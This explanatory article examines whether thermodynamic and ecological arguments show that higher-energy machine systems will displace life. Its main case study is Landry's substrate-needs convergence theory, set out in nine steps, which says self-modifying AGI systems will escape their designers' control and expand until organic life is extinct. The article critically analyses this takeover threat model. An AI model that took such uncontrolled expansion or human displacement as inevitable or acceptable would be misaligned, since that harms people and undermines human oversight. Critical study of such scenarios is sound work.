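# Do thermodynamic arguments show that higher-energy machine systems will outcompete biology?

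## What do energy, power and competition mean here?

Thermodynamics is the branch of physics that deals with heat, work and the conversion of energy from one form to another. It grew out of the study of steam engines. Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, trace it from Sadi Carnot's 1824 book on heat engines, through Rudolf Clausius, who stated the second law in the 1850s and introduced the idea of entropy, to Alfred Lotka, who connected the physics with natural selection in 1922. Ecology is the study of how living things interact with each other and their surroundings. The question of whether machines could displace living things by controlling more energy draws on both sciences, which give several of its key words ("power", "efficient", "fit") narrower meanings than they have in ordinary speech.

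### Energy and free energy

Energy is a quantity that takes many forms, such as motion, heat, light, chemical energy and height above the ground, and whose total never changes. *Conservation of Energy*, from The Feynman Lectures on Physics, compares it to a child's 28 indestructible blocks. When the child's mother counts fewer than 28, she finds one under the rug, or works out from the level of the dirty bathwater how many have sunk. Once she allows for hidden blocks and any that were brought in or taken away, the total is always 28. Energy isn't made of blocks, but each form has a formula for calculating its amount, and the sum of those amounts stays constant. The conservation of energy is the first law of thermodynamics, and it rules out a machine that keeps delivering more energy than it takes in.

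The second law rules out some machines that the first law alone would permit. Seawater holds an enormous amount of energy in the random motion of its molecules, and a ship that propelled itself just by cooling the sea would conserve energy but violate the second law. Physicists call such a device a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. Richard Feynman spent a lecture on a ratchet and pawl that at first appears to be one, as Groom recalls in *The making of chapter 46 of the Feynman Lectures*.

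The second law concerns entropy, a measurable quantity whose total rises whenever heat passes from something hot to something colder. The change in entropy is the heat transferred divided by the absolute temperature, which is measured in kelvins (K) from absolute zero. *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a chapter of a free OpenStax college textbook, gives an example. When 4,000 joules of heat leave a reservoir at 600 K, its entropy falls by 4,000/600, or 6.67 joules per kelvin. When the same heat enters a reservoir at 250 K, that reservoir's entropy rises by 16.0, so the total rises by 9.33. Under the second law, the total never falls, which is why heat does not flow from cold to hot unaided and why a refrigerator needs power.

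All 4,000 joules still exist after the transfer, but fewer of them can become work. A perfect engine working between 600 K and 100 K would have turned them into 3,333 joules of work. Once the heat is at 250 K, a perfect engine can get only 2,400 joules of work from it. The missing 933 joules equal the rise in entropy multiplied by the lowest temperature in use (9.33 × 100). The part of a system's energy that can become work is its free energy, sometimes called exergy or available energy. Free energy is also lost when a jug of water at 40 °C is mixed with an equal jug at 20 °C. The resulting water at 30 °C holds the same total energy, but the temperature difference that a heat engine needs is gone.

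### Power, efficiency and dissipation

Power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts (joules per second). Someone who runs up a flight of stairs gains the same potential energy as someone who walks, but in less time, and so at a higher power. A single system has several powers at once, so we need to specify which one we mean. In a petrol car, fuel brings energy into the engine at a much higher rate than energy reaches the wheels. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, a guide that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for the US government, 12–30% of the fuel's energy moves the car. Most of the rest leaves the engine as heat.

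For anything that maintains or copies itself, useful power is the part of its power intake that goes into its own upkeep, growth or reproduction rather than escaping as heat during conversion. For a hen, it is the part of the power from her grain that goes into repairing muscle and producing feathers and eggs. Efficiency is useful power divided by power intake. An engine that takes in 100 kilowatts at 15% efficiency delivers 15 kilowatts. One that takes in 40 kilowatts at 30% efficiency delivers only 12, even though it is twice as efficient. Saying that one system "has more energy" or "uses energy better" therefore doesn't specify whether its intake, efficiency or useful power is larger.

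Efficiency figures also depend on what counts as useful. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is energy?* puts the human body's efficiency at turning food into useful work at under 5% most of the time. But a sleeping body is repairing itself, which an ecologist would count as useful. Gianinetti (2026), in *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power*, counts maintenance, growth and reproduction, but divides by all the free energy available to the organism, including what it doesn't take in. A plant that absorbs only half the available light therefore scores lower than it would if the measure divided by absorbed light alone.

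Dissipation is the degrading of free energy into heat. Brakes are designed to do this, turning a car's kinetic energy into heat that warms the brakes and then the air. The rate of dissipation divided by the temperature gives the rate of entropy production, so a 1,500-watt heater in a room at 300 K (27 °C) produces 5 joules per kelvin of entropy every second.

How much free energy a system holds at any moment depends on both supply and dissipation. *How does the earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (2011) sets this out as a balance:

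change in free energy per second = power added − rate of dissipation

A store of free energy behaves much like a bath with the tap running and the plug out. If the store drains in proportion to its size, so that a joule stays in it for an average time τ, the level settles where free energy = power added × τ. A system with a smaller inflow can therefore hold a larger store. One that gains 100 watts of free energy and holds each joule for an average of ten days ends up with two and a half times the store of one that gains 200 watts and holds each joule for an average of two days.

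### Why organisms and machines need a continuing supply

Everything that happens in a living body produces entropy. A body that could not get rid of it would soon drift to equilibrium, the state in which differences of temperature and chemistry have evened out and nothing further happens. Schrödinger (1944) wrote in *What is Life?* that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". In a note to the chapter, he said he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing for physicists. He also withdrew his mockery of restaurant menus that list the energy in each dish. He had argued that the listing was absurd because an adult's energy content stays constant and one calorie is as good as another. His colleague F. Simon objected that the energy does matter, and Schrödinger agreed, because the body has to replace the energy it loses as heat, and giving off heat is how it disposes of surplus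 entropy.

A working machine is in the same position. It stops when the supply stops, and it overheats if the heat cannot get out. But an unplugged lathe can sit intact for years, while a starved mouse dies within days. The lathe still rusts, because iron corrodes in air on its own, as OpenStax's *Spontaneity* points out, and rust does not turn back into iron without chemical treatment. Maintaining or expanding a stock of machines therefore takes free energy for mining, smelting, repair and replacement, in addition to what the machines use while running.

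Organisms and factories can build orderly things out of less orderly ones without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because entropy can fall in one place as long as it rises by more somewhere else. OpenStax gives the example of someone who digs up iron ore, makes steel and builds a bridge. The bridge has lower entropy than the ore, but making it raises the entropy of the surroundings by a larger amount.

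The entropy produced when the Earth absorbs sunlight far exceeds the entropy decrease needed for life as a whole. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, compared the two in reply to creationists who claim that evolution is thermodynamically impossible. The Earth absorbs sunlight at about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, which at 300 K produces some 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules per kelvin of entropy each second. Bunn deliberately overestimated the decrease by comparing living matter, treated as having no entropy at all, with a dead Earth on which all the same atoms float in the atmosphere as simple gas. He also multiplied the carbon in living matter by a hundred to cover the other elements. Even with these assumptions, sunlight produces enough entropy in less than a year to offset all the order in the living world.

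"Order" is a loose word here, and physicists disagree about how it relates to entropy. OpenStax treats entropy, disorder and energy unavailable for work as essentially the same thing, whereas *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) calls identifying entropy with disorder "totally unfounded". The engine example above uses only heat, temperature and work, so this disagreement doesn't affect it.

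### Fitness and competition

Fitness is expected success in surviving and leaving copies in a given environment. A cactus that thrives on a dry windowsill would rot in a bog. Biologists often measure fitness by counting an individual's viable offspring relative to those of others. Growth rate is the speed at which a population multiplies. Mould on a slice of bread, for example, might double its area every day. Eventually a shortage of some resource, called the limiting resource, holds growth back. For a tomato plant in a dark kitchen, that resource is light, so extra fertiliser doesn't help. Gianinetti holds that free energy is practically always limiting. This looks too strong as a general rule, because algae in a sunlit lake can run out of nitrogen or phosphorus while they still have more than enough light.

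Competitive exclusion is the elimination of one population by another that depends on the same limiting resource. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". It applies when the two populations do not interbreed, make their living in the same way and in the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster. To show why a slight difference is enough, Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined holdings reach two million dollars, the bank takes back one million, from each in proportion to what they have. The second depositor eventually owns everything, but if the two start with equal amounts and interest compounds yearly, the first depositor's share takes roughly 47,000 years to fall to 1%.

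Coexistence means that both populations last, and Hardin thought this required some ecological difference between them. Two cafés on one street can both survive if one mainly sells breakfast and the other dinner. Hardin also thought that no observation could by itself refute the competitive exclusion principle. If two similar species continue to live side by side, ecologists conclude that the species must differ in some unnoticed way, and look for the difference. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means that nobody can use the principle to determine in advance whether two particular populations are complete competitors.

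Later theory weakened the exclusion principle further. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a mathematical model in which any number of species can live on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs that this was impossible had all assumed linear growth rates, meaning that each extra unit of a resource adds the same amount to growth. In real organisms, each extra unit often adds less as the resource becomes more plentiful. Sharing a scarce resource therefore creates pressure towards exclusion but does not guarantee it.

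Competitors can also hurt each other in two ways. In exploitative competition, one uses up a shared resource before the other can get it, as when a tall tree catches the light before it reaches the seedlings below. In interference competition, one directly harms the other or keeps it away from the resource. Gianinetti lists examples: moulds and soil bacteria release antibiotics that kill rivals for nutrients, some plants stunt their neighbours with toxins, and animals drive others off their territories. Being better at using a resource decides the outcome only when competitors don't interfere with each other. When they do, a less efficient user can exclude a more efficient one if it has the resources to sustain the fight.

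### Possibility, rate and persistence

Arguments from energy tend to conflate three questions: whether a change is physically possible, how fast it happens, and which of several possible systems remains afterwards.

Diamond illustrates the difference between whether a change can happen and how fast it happens. At ordinary pressure graphite is the stable form of carbon, and diamond turns into it spontaneously, meaning without being continually driven from outside. At everyday temperatures the change is too slow to measure, and OpenStax notes that it becomes easy to measure only at around 1,000–2,000 K. The atoms cannot rearrange until a great many strong bonds have broken, and Moore, Zhou and Garand (2021), in *Chemistry 109 Fall 2021*, compare the energy this takes to that of pulling nearly the whole crystal apart and rebuilding it. Spontaneous radioactive decay also varies widely in speed.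 Technetium-99m has a half-life of about six hours, and uranium-238 has one of more than four billion years. Bunn's calculation likewise concerns what is possible, not how fast it happens. Sunlight could produce enough entropy within a year to offset the decrease that life requires, but evolution took some four billion years.

A diamond persists without being supplied with anything because a barrier protects it. A mouse persists only as long as it eats, and a population of mice outlasts each mouse by replacing those that die. When several such populations need the same things, which ones persist depends on which others are present, on what each can do to the others, and partly on luck. For more than a decade, the ecologist Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. Both species could multiply in flour, but Hardin reports that one died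 out completely in every experiment. It was not always the same species, and under some fixed conditions Park's group could not get a consistent winner however carefully it controlled the set-up.

The first and second laws of thermodynamics do not determine which systems outcompete others, since countless arrangements of matter satisfy them equally well. The maximum power principle is an attempt to identify which of those arrangements last. According to the principle, selection favours systems that obtain the most useful power their constraints allow.

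## What is the argument that machines with more energy will displace life?

The philosopher Forrest Landry has made the fullest case that machines will displace life because they work at higher energies. He set it out in a dialogue, *No People as Pets*. Roman Yen summarised it for general readers, with notes from Landry, in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The conclusion is that any attempt to build or use artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually kill all carbon-based life on Earth. Yen relies on the idea that the system with more energy wins, which is similar to the maximum power principle, though he never mentions that principle.

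AGI usually means AI that can do more or less any task a person can, but Yen defines it as any machine that can expand itself and has no limits on the decisions it makes. This definition excludes a chatbot whose chips and electricity come from companies staffed by people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on Landry's theory, likewise restricts the claim to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. The argument is therefore about machine systems, meaning machines together with the mines, factories and power supply needed to maintain and copy them.

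### From temperature to competition

All software runs on hardware, so an AGI must look after its hardware to do anything else. Yen expects that hardware to be silicon, because silicon factories already exist and the raw material is little more than compressed sand. He calls both the chips and their raw material "silica", which strictly means silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand.

Yen places carbon reactions generally between −100 and 500 °C, and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. He says silica chemistry therefore involves much more energy, as well as a wider range of pressures and more chemical elements. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, gives the example of chip-making in *The Control Problem* (2023). It requires a melt at over 1,400 °C, while finished chips compute best when very cold. A human body would burn at the first temperature and freeze at the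 second. (Ellen gives the 1,400 °C figure for silicon dioxide, which melts at about 1,700 °C. It is roughly the melting point of silicon.) In a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry added that chip factories already keep people out of their clean rooms, where dust and moisture would spoil the work. He expects conditions that suit machines to become steadily less bearable for people.

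These temperatures show how much heat is needed to make or reshape a material, not how much power a system commands. Needing a high temperature can be a handicap, since a potter must have a kiln at 1,000 °C while a snail makes its shell at outdoor temperatures. Yen nevertheless treats higher energy as a strength as well as a need. The best argument for this is that a system able to melt quartz routinely must already have powerful energy sources, which it could use against anything in its way.

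Landry's example is that no animal can stop a bulldozer and no tree can grow wood that resists a saw. A 300-kilowatt bulldozer delivers as much mechanical power as 4,000 people each working at a steady 75 watts. Landry thinks people will be no more able to stop the spread of machines than wild animals are now able to stop the spread of human roads, farms and cities.

### Machines without predators or decomposers

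In a forest, fungi and bacteria break down a fallen tree, and other plants reuse its atoms. Yen argues that no living thing could eat or decompose a machine, so machines would enter the living world like a new species with no natural enemies. They would take atoms that living things also need and not return them. Landry draws the same contrast on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that technology moves materials in a line, from the ground to a product to a landfill, while life moves them in cycles.

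Life does not recycle everything either. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) mentions calcium shells that pile up, and hydrocarbons buried before fungi evolved that could digest lignin, the tough material in wood. Life as a whole survived these losses. The outcome depends on how fast machines would remove atoms compared with how fast other processes return them, and Yen gives no figures for either rate. Machines could also reuse their own scrap, since melting old steel takes less energy than smelting ore. This would relieve the pressure on life only if the stock of machines stopped growing, so this step of the argument depends more on continued growth than on the lack of decomposers.

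Yen also considers machines built from carbon, with chips made of carbon nanotubes. He argues that they would still compete with life for atoms, and might still reduce the oxygen and water around them to protect their parts. This makes the argument harder to rebut, but it also makes the temperature figures less important than they first seem, because machines that worked at body temperature could also compete with life.

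### The barrier and the three markets

If machines and living things need different conditions, life can last only behind a barrier. Yen argues that machines would have to build it, because only machine-made materials could withstand the temperatures, pressures and poisons outside. Machines would also have to choose to maintain it, because people would lack the energy to stop machines from breaking through. And the barrier would have to stay perfect forever, since one gap could let in a machine that copies itself until it has used up everything alive. The need for a perfect barrier comes from limits of control, not from energy.

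Yen then asks what people could offer machines in return for maintaining the barrier. He holds that all human trade derives from three markets, and he tests each of them:

- **Physical labour.** Bodies use energy less efficiently than machines and cannot work at the same temperatures and pressures.
- **Intelligence.** Machines will surpass people as long as they have abundant energy.
- **Reproduction.** Machines and people share nothing like a common genetic code, so this market never existed between them.

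With nothing to gain from people, machines would have no reason to keep them alive, even as pets.

The claim about efficiency is too broad. Ellen, who defends the same conclusion, grants that human brains process information with far less energy than current chips. His case rests more on how quickly machines can copy code and multiply hardware. A bigger problem is that having nothing to trade doesn't mean having no value. People put out seed for garden birds, though the birds have nothing to trade. Linda, a commenter on Yen's post, similarly objected that the argument only restates the usual alignment problem, that an AI will not care about people unless someone builds it to. The argument doesn't show that nobody could build an AI that cares.

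### Does alignment require a shared metabolism?

Landry replied that alignment, meaning that an AI acts in people's interests, itself depends on metabolism. Metabolism is how a body takes in energy and materials and uses them to keep itself going. Landry argues that an aligned AI has to act, and acting takes useful energy from the surroundings, so the AI must have some kind of metabolism. It must spend some of that energy on staying able to act. To count as aligned, it must also use energy in ways that leave people able to feed and maintain themselves. Landry concludes that "what supports a common metabolism will also support a common alignment", and that nothing else can.

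Landry's general theory of alignment convergence holds that, over time, two agents become aligned at least to the degree that they share metabolic processes, and diverge to the degree that those processes differ. Machines use different forms of energy and a much wider set of chemical elements than any organism does, so Landry expects them to diverge from people whatever goals they begin with. Even a sympathetic reader replied that the argument moved very quickly from energy to metabolism to economic exchange.

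Taken literally, the theory conflicts with familiar facts about animals and plants. Wolf packs fight each other over territory even though they have the same metabolism. Bees and flowering plants help each other reproduce even though bees live on sugar and plants on sunlight. Hardin's exclusion principle even suggests the opposite of the theory, since it predicts the harshest competition between populations that make their living in the same way.

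A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Creatures that breathe the same air all suffer if one of them ruins it, so shared needs give each some reason for restraint. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary of Landry's wider theory, relies on this point. Petillo writes that humanity has some hope of not destroying the natural world because it depends on that world to survive, and that machines would not. Machines would then lack one important reason to protect life, but they could have others, including goals their designers gave them.

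*AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) also ties agency to metabolism. Living things must keep acting to stay alive, whereas current AI systems pursue goals set from outside and have no drive to persist. On this view, general intelligence would require something like hunger. This supports Landry's link between agency and energy, but not his claim that different metabolisms must produce conflicting aims.

### Where the wider theory rests on energy

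Landry's wider theory, substrate-needs convergence, holds that self-sustaining machine systems will evolve towards conditions that suit them and kill organic life. (A system's "substrate" is the physical material it is made of.) The machines need not intend this. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry compared them to the first cells. Cells that could not reproduce died out, and he argued that the machine parts that last will likewise be the ones whose effects happen to help them persist and multiply. He thought machines a tenth as clever as people would be enough for this to happen.

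Petillo sets out the theory in nine steps, which rest on quite different kinds of support:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. No system can fully sense, model and act on its surroundings | Limits of control |
| 2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects it cannot foresee | Limits of control |
| 3. Some of its parts come to favour growth more than it intended | Variation and selection |
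| 4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals | Variation and selection |
| 5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have | Limits of control |
| 6. Parts that best serve their own needs gradually replace the rest | Variation and selection |
| 7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Chemistry and energy |
| 8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Energy, speed and materials |
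| 9. Machines expand until all biological life is gone | All the steps above |

Energy is relevant only to steps 7 and 8, which Petillo covers in just a few sentences. He regards the incompatibility as uncontroversial because silicon wafers are made using deadly temperatures and chemicals. He also regards it as uncontroversial that the competitive advantage is plausible, but leaves the question of how likely it is to other writers. Readers of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued mainly about step 5. One objected that engineers often stop small errors from building up. The reply included a concession that the conclusion fails if step 5 is false.

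The argument uses control and selection to explain why machines would keep expanding whatever their designers wanted, and energy to explain why life would lose as they expanded. A large advantage in power would not by itself displace life if people or well-designed machines could limit the expansion. Machines that nobody could limit might poison the living world even without having more power than it does.

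The theory concerns a slow process, which Landry distinguishes from the sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine that many other writers fear. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, he speaks of harm that would appear over hundreds of years. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the selection would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen gives reasons, including that hardware takes days to months to produce while humans take decades to reproduce, but he does not derive the figure from them.

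### The argument as five premises

Other writers have argued for related conclusions. Effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, argue from entropy that thermodynamics favours systems that dissipate more free energy. The engineer K. Eric Drexler warned of artificial plants that could crowd out real ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected competing machine industries to push the prices of energy and land beyond what people could afford.

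Without the details of any one version, the argument from energy needs five premises:

1. Machine systems command more power than living things do.
2. More power, or a wider operating range, brings success in competition.
3. Machine systems and living things need the same resources.
4. Success means exclusion, not coexistence.
5. Nothing else intervenes.

Together these claims imply that machines will displace life, but only the first two are about energy, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

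We can measure whether machines command more power than living things once we specify which power we mean. The premise compares whole systems, so showing that a bulldozer is more powerful than an elephant isn't enough. We have to count the power that mines, refineries and factories take in, as well as the power that every leaf captures. A machine system that uses most of its intake for smelting and repair may also have little left for growth.

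Researchers need competition experiments and field studies to test whether more power brings success, with the heavier energy user actually replacing the lighter one. Claims about operating range need separate evidence. Ellen expects hardware both to withstand and to require heat, cold and pressure that would kill a person. Withstanding a wide range of conditions is an advantage, but requiring extreme ones, such as a furnace to make spare parts, is a disadvantage.

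Comparing what machines and life each use would show which resources they both need. Land, sunlight and water are obvious candidates. A commenter on Ellen's post pointed out that machines can also use the rest of the solar system. Landry says that machines and life have very different needs, but also that they will fight over the same atoms. These claims are in some tension, but they can both be true if machines take some shared resources and also spoil the surroundings with heat or poisons. Spoiling the surroundings is interference competition, and it would harm life even if machines and life shared no resources.

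Outcompeting other life doesn't always mean eliminating it. Armstrong and McGehee's model shows that sharing a few resources doesn't guarantee that one competitor will exclude another. The same commenter compared the rise of machines to the spread of oxygen-breathing life, which is thought to have wiped out most of the earlier ecosystem of microbes that lived without oxygen. But such microbes still live in mud and in animal guts. Yen cites chimpanzees as a species that people have outcompeted, but they also survive, in much reduced numbers. Petillo considers whether machines would leave the last pockets of life alone because they had little to gain from them. He replies that selection constantly acts on every part of the machine system, so sceptics must explain why any place would stay off limits indefinitely.

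The argument assumes that nothing else intervenes, including law, ownership, the machines' goals and people's ability to cut off the power. Measurements of energy cannot establish that assumption. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested that people could turn off the electricity, and Landry agreed that this would work in the short term. Rutt also proposed banning machines that modify themselves or grow without human direction. Landry thought a ban might help for a while, but that economic competition would work against it and there were too many feedback routes to close them all. He thinks people can still keep machines from displacing life by agreeing not to start the process at all.

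## What does the maximum power principle say?

The maximum power principle, which ecologists have argued about for a century, ties survival to useful power. Some writers on AI rely on a similar premise, that more power brings success in competition. The principle's main proponents meant different things by power, and they attached conditions that are easy to leave out.

### From Boltzmann to Lotka

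In 1886 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that living things compete for low entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth (quoted in Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). A modern ecologist would call this free energy. Boltzmann thought animals do not struggle for raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant, or for energy as such, because any object holds plenty of it as heat. For example, a lizard on a warm rock at night has more heat beneath it than it could ever use, but it still needs food.

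Boltzmann's remark leaves open which competitors win. Alfred Lotka, an American biophysicist, took up that question in two 1922 papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The first, *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, starts from the idea that the advantage goes to the organisms that best direct free energy into preserving their species.

Lotka argued that natural selection tends to increase the total energy flowing through living things. In a meadow whose plants catch only part of the sunlight, for example, a new variety can spread by taking light from other plants, which leaves the total unchanged. It can also spread by catching light that used to fall on bare soil, which raises the total. Lotka argued that selection preserves organisms that capture unused energy in this way whenever they arise. He similarly argued that selection favours organisms that turn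 more matter into living tissue, as long as spare atoms of the right kinds and spare free energy are available.

When matter runs short, the flow of energy can still grow if atoms circulate faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced 1.37 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilocalories of food a year, enough for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year instead of one, the same land would feed twice as many people, with no change in the average amount of crop standing in the fields. In the bath analogy, the inflow doubles but the level stays the same because each joule stays in the bath for half as long.

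Lotka concluded from these cases that natural selection tends to make the energy flux through the system as large as its constraints allow. The conclusion depends on some matter and some free energy remaining unused, a condition he repeated throughout the paper. When the supply of free energy is limited, he wrote, the organism that uses the energy it captures most economically has the advantage. When the supply can expand, economy still helps, but sooner or later two equally economical species will compete, and the one better at tapping new sources will have the advantage.

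Lotka called the paper preliminary. Selection can only choose among the types of organism that arise, so evolution increases the flux only if suitable types are among them. Lotka thought this probable, given the huge variety of possible organisms, but not certain. He also admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" still had to be worked out.

In his second paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, Lotka placed selection alongside the laws of thermodynamics. According to Hall and McWhirter, he proposed that selection helps determine which of the many events those laws permit will happen.

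Some modern admirers are more confident than Lotka was. Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics does guarantee that every organism needs free energy, but not that an organism with more of it leaves more descendants. A dog that eats twice as much as it needs gains weight, but it doesn't have twice as many puppies. The claim that more energy leads to more descendants is biological, and it holds only where energy limits reproduction.

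### Odum and Pinkerton's version

Lotka defined energy flux as the free energy that a system absorbs and dissipates per unit of time. By that measure, energy an animal wastes counts as much as energy it turns into offspring. In a 1955 paper, *Time's Speed Regulator*, the ecologist Howard T. Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton credited Lotka with the idea but changed the measure to power output in the form of growth, reproduction and maintenance. Hall and McWhirter's slides, *Energy and Evolution*, quote Odum and Pinkerton's postulate that, in the right circumstances, the systems that survive are those with the greatest power output. Odum and Pinkerton applied this to living systems and many non-living ones.

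The low efficiency of photosynthesis had puzzled Odum. He and Pinkerton suggested that more efficient processes run more slowly, and they illustrated this with Atwood's machine, a rope over a pulley with a basket at each end. Rocks falling in one basket lift coal in the other. If the rocks are far heavier than the coal, a little coal rises quickly, and most of the energy becomes heat when the rocks hit the ground. If the two baskets weigh almost the same, a lot of coal rises very slowly. Useful power is greatest with a load between these extremes.

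An electric circuit shows the same trade-off with simpler arithmetic. A 100-volt source with an internal resistance of 10 ohms powers a device, called the load, with a resistance of R ohms. The same current flows through both resistances, so the power in each is proportional to its resistance. The load's power is useful, and the rest heats the source.

current = 100 / (10 + R)

efficiency (η) = R / (10 + R)

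power drawn = 100 × current = 1,000 × (1 − η)

useful power = η × power drawn = 1,000 × η × (1 − η)

| Load | Current | Efficiency | Power drawn | Useful power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ohms | 1 amp | 90% | 100 W | 90 W |
| 10 ohms | 5 amps | 50% | 500 W | 250 W |
| 1.1 ohms | 9 amps | 10% | 900 W | 90 W |
| 0 ohms (short circuit) | 10 amps | 0% | 1,000 W | 0 W |

Useful power peaks at an efficiency of 50%, because η × (1 − η) equals ¼ − (η − ½)², which is largest when η is one half. The short circuit draws the most power and delivers none of it. The circuit draws nine times as much power at 10% efficiency as at 90%, but the load receives 90 watts in both cases. A system that takes in more power than another therefore doesn't necessarily have more useful power.

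Muscles have a similar limit. In *Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load*, Goupil, Ouerdane and colleagues (2017) model an animal's metabolism as an energy converter and compare exhaustion to a short circuit. An animal that pushes itself far beyond the effort that gives the most mechanical power uses all its muscle power inside its body, with none left for movement. Goupil and colleagues regard maximum power as one possible operating state of such a converter, not as a fundamental principle.

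Odum and Pinkerton combined physics with a claim about selection, and the physics can be right even if the claim is wrong. The circuit equations show which load receives the most power, but they don't imply that anything will choose that load. For example, someone designing a torch for a long camping trip would accept a dimmer bulb to make the battery last.

### When the 50% figure fails

Odum later treated 50% as a general rule. In *The Ecosystem, Energy, and Human Values* (1977), he wrote that maximum power requires about half the energy flowing out of each store to disperse and half to enter a new store. He applied the principle to ecosystems, civilisations and human feelings. But he also wrote in the same paper that perhaps no more than 10% of the energy is left after each step of a food chain or an industrial chain, which is hard to reconcile with 50%.

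The 50% figure applies only when the voltage and internal resistance are fixed and the load can vary. If the load instead stays at 10 ohms and an engineer cuts the internal resistance from 10 ohms to 1, useful power rises from 250 to 826 watts and efficiency from 50% to 91%. The trade-off between power and efficiency applies to a given piece of equipment at different settings, so a rival with better equipment can have more of both.

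A limited store of energy also changes the best setting. If the source is a 1,000 watt-hour battery, a load at 50% efficiency gets 250 watts for two hours, or 500 watt-hours. A load at 90% efficiency gets 90 watts, but for ten hours, so it receives 900 watt-hours. Hall and McWhirter note that Odum and Pinkerton themselves thought higher efficiency was best where raw materials were limited, which is close to what Lotka had said about limited free energy.

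Even Atwood's machine reaches maximum power at an efficiency of 61.8%, rather than 50%, according to *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems* (Glazier, 2024). We can derive this by starting the baskets from rest and averaging the power over the whole drop. If the coal weighs a fraction x of what the rocks weigh, the efficiency is also x. The acceleration is proportional to (1 − x)/(1 + x), and the average speed is proportional to the square root of the acceleration. Useful power is therefore proportional to x√((1 − x)/(1 + x)), which is largest when x² + x = 1, or x = 0.618. The peak is fairly flat, though, so a load at 50% still gets about 96% of the maximum power.

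Heat engines have a different optimum. According to *Tools of finite time thermodynamics*, an engine whose losses all occur as heat passes in and out has an efficiency at maximum power of 1 − √(T<sub>L</sub>/T<sub>H</sub>), where T<sub>H</sub> and T<sub>L</sub> are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. Between 600 K and 300 K, a perfect engine would reach 50% efficiency, but only by running infinitely slowly. At maximum power the efficiency is 29%, or 59% of the ideal. *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production* therefore leaves the best combination of load and speed to be found by experiment for each system. The general lesson, which is weaker than Odum's rule, is that many energy converters deliver the most useful power at less than their highest efficiency.

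### What counts as useful power?

Some of the disagreement about the principle is over what Lotka meant. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, argues that Lotka consistently wrote about free energy, not energy in general, and points to his citation of Boltzmann. Sciubba also finds that Lotka's principle can be restated in terms of entropy production only under strict extra conditions. Hall and McWhirter accept that Lotka was discussing free energy, but reply that he did not distinguish useful from useless dissipation. Both points seem right. A bonfire uses up a lot of free energy without building anything, so specifying free energy doesn't settle how much of it helps the system survive.

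Odum's version requires a way to add up all the useful things a system does with its energy. This is easy for a circuit but very hard for an ecosystem, whose members use energy to build wood, fix nitrogen, pump water and chase prey. A joule used for one of these tasks usually can't replace a joule used for another, so the total can rise while the ecosystem runs short of something essential.

Odum tried to solve this problem by weighting each form of energy by the amount of sunlight needed to produce it. In his 1977 figures, one calorie of coal represents 2,000 calories of sunlight, one calorie of human food represents 20,000, and one calorie of educated human service represents two million. He later called the weighted quantity "emergy". Hall and McWhirter defend its use but acknowledge that it is unclear how far back in time the count should go. The weights also measure the energy used to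 make something, which may differ from how useful it is. A peacock's tail, for example, takes a lot of energy to grow but doesn't help the bird escape a tiger.

### Does selection favour power or efficiency?

Glazier objects that power and efficiency often rise together in living things. He found only a few clear cases of the trade-off that Odum and Pinkerton expected, and many of the opposite. For example, microbes, fish and farm animals that grow faster often turn a larger share of their food into growth. In data on 20 animal populations, those that produced new tissue faster also tended to do so more efficiently.

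Part of the explanation is that an animal must use energy to stay alive before it can grow. Suppose a calf needs 60 watts for maintenance. Ignoring conversion losses, it has a quarter of its intake left for growth if it takes in 80 watts, and half if it takes in 120. Efficiency here means the share of intake that goes to growth, whereas Odum and Pinkerton also counted maintenance as useful, so some of the conflict comes from different definitions of efficiency.

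But accounting doesn't explain the whole link between speed and efficiency. Among 11 rodent species, faster-growing young also grew more efficiently, even after researchers subtracted the mother's upkeep. Glazier also cites the argument that the same changes in body chemistry can make a process both faster and more efficient. If so, selection may increase both. Such changes would resemble lowering the circuit's internal resistance.

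Glazier proposes that trade-offs between power and efficiency occur mainly when organisms take in resources, and that the two tend to rise together when organisms use what they have already absorbed. Water fleas fit the first part of this proposal, because they absorb a smaller share of their food when they absorb it faster. He adds that some supposed examples of maximum power actually show maximum efficiency at moderate power. Cars travel furthest per litre of fuel at moderate speeds, and many animals use the least energy per kilometre at a moderate pace.

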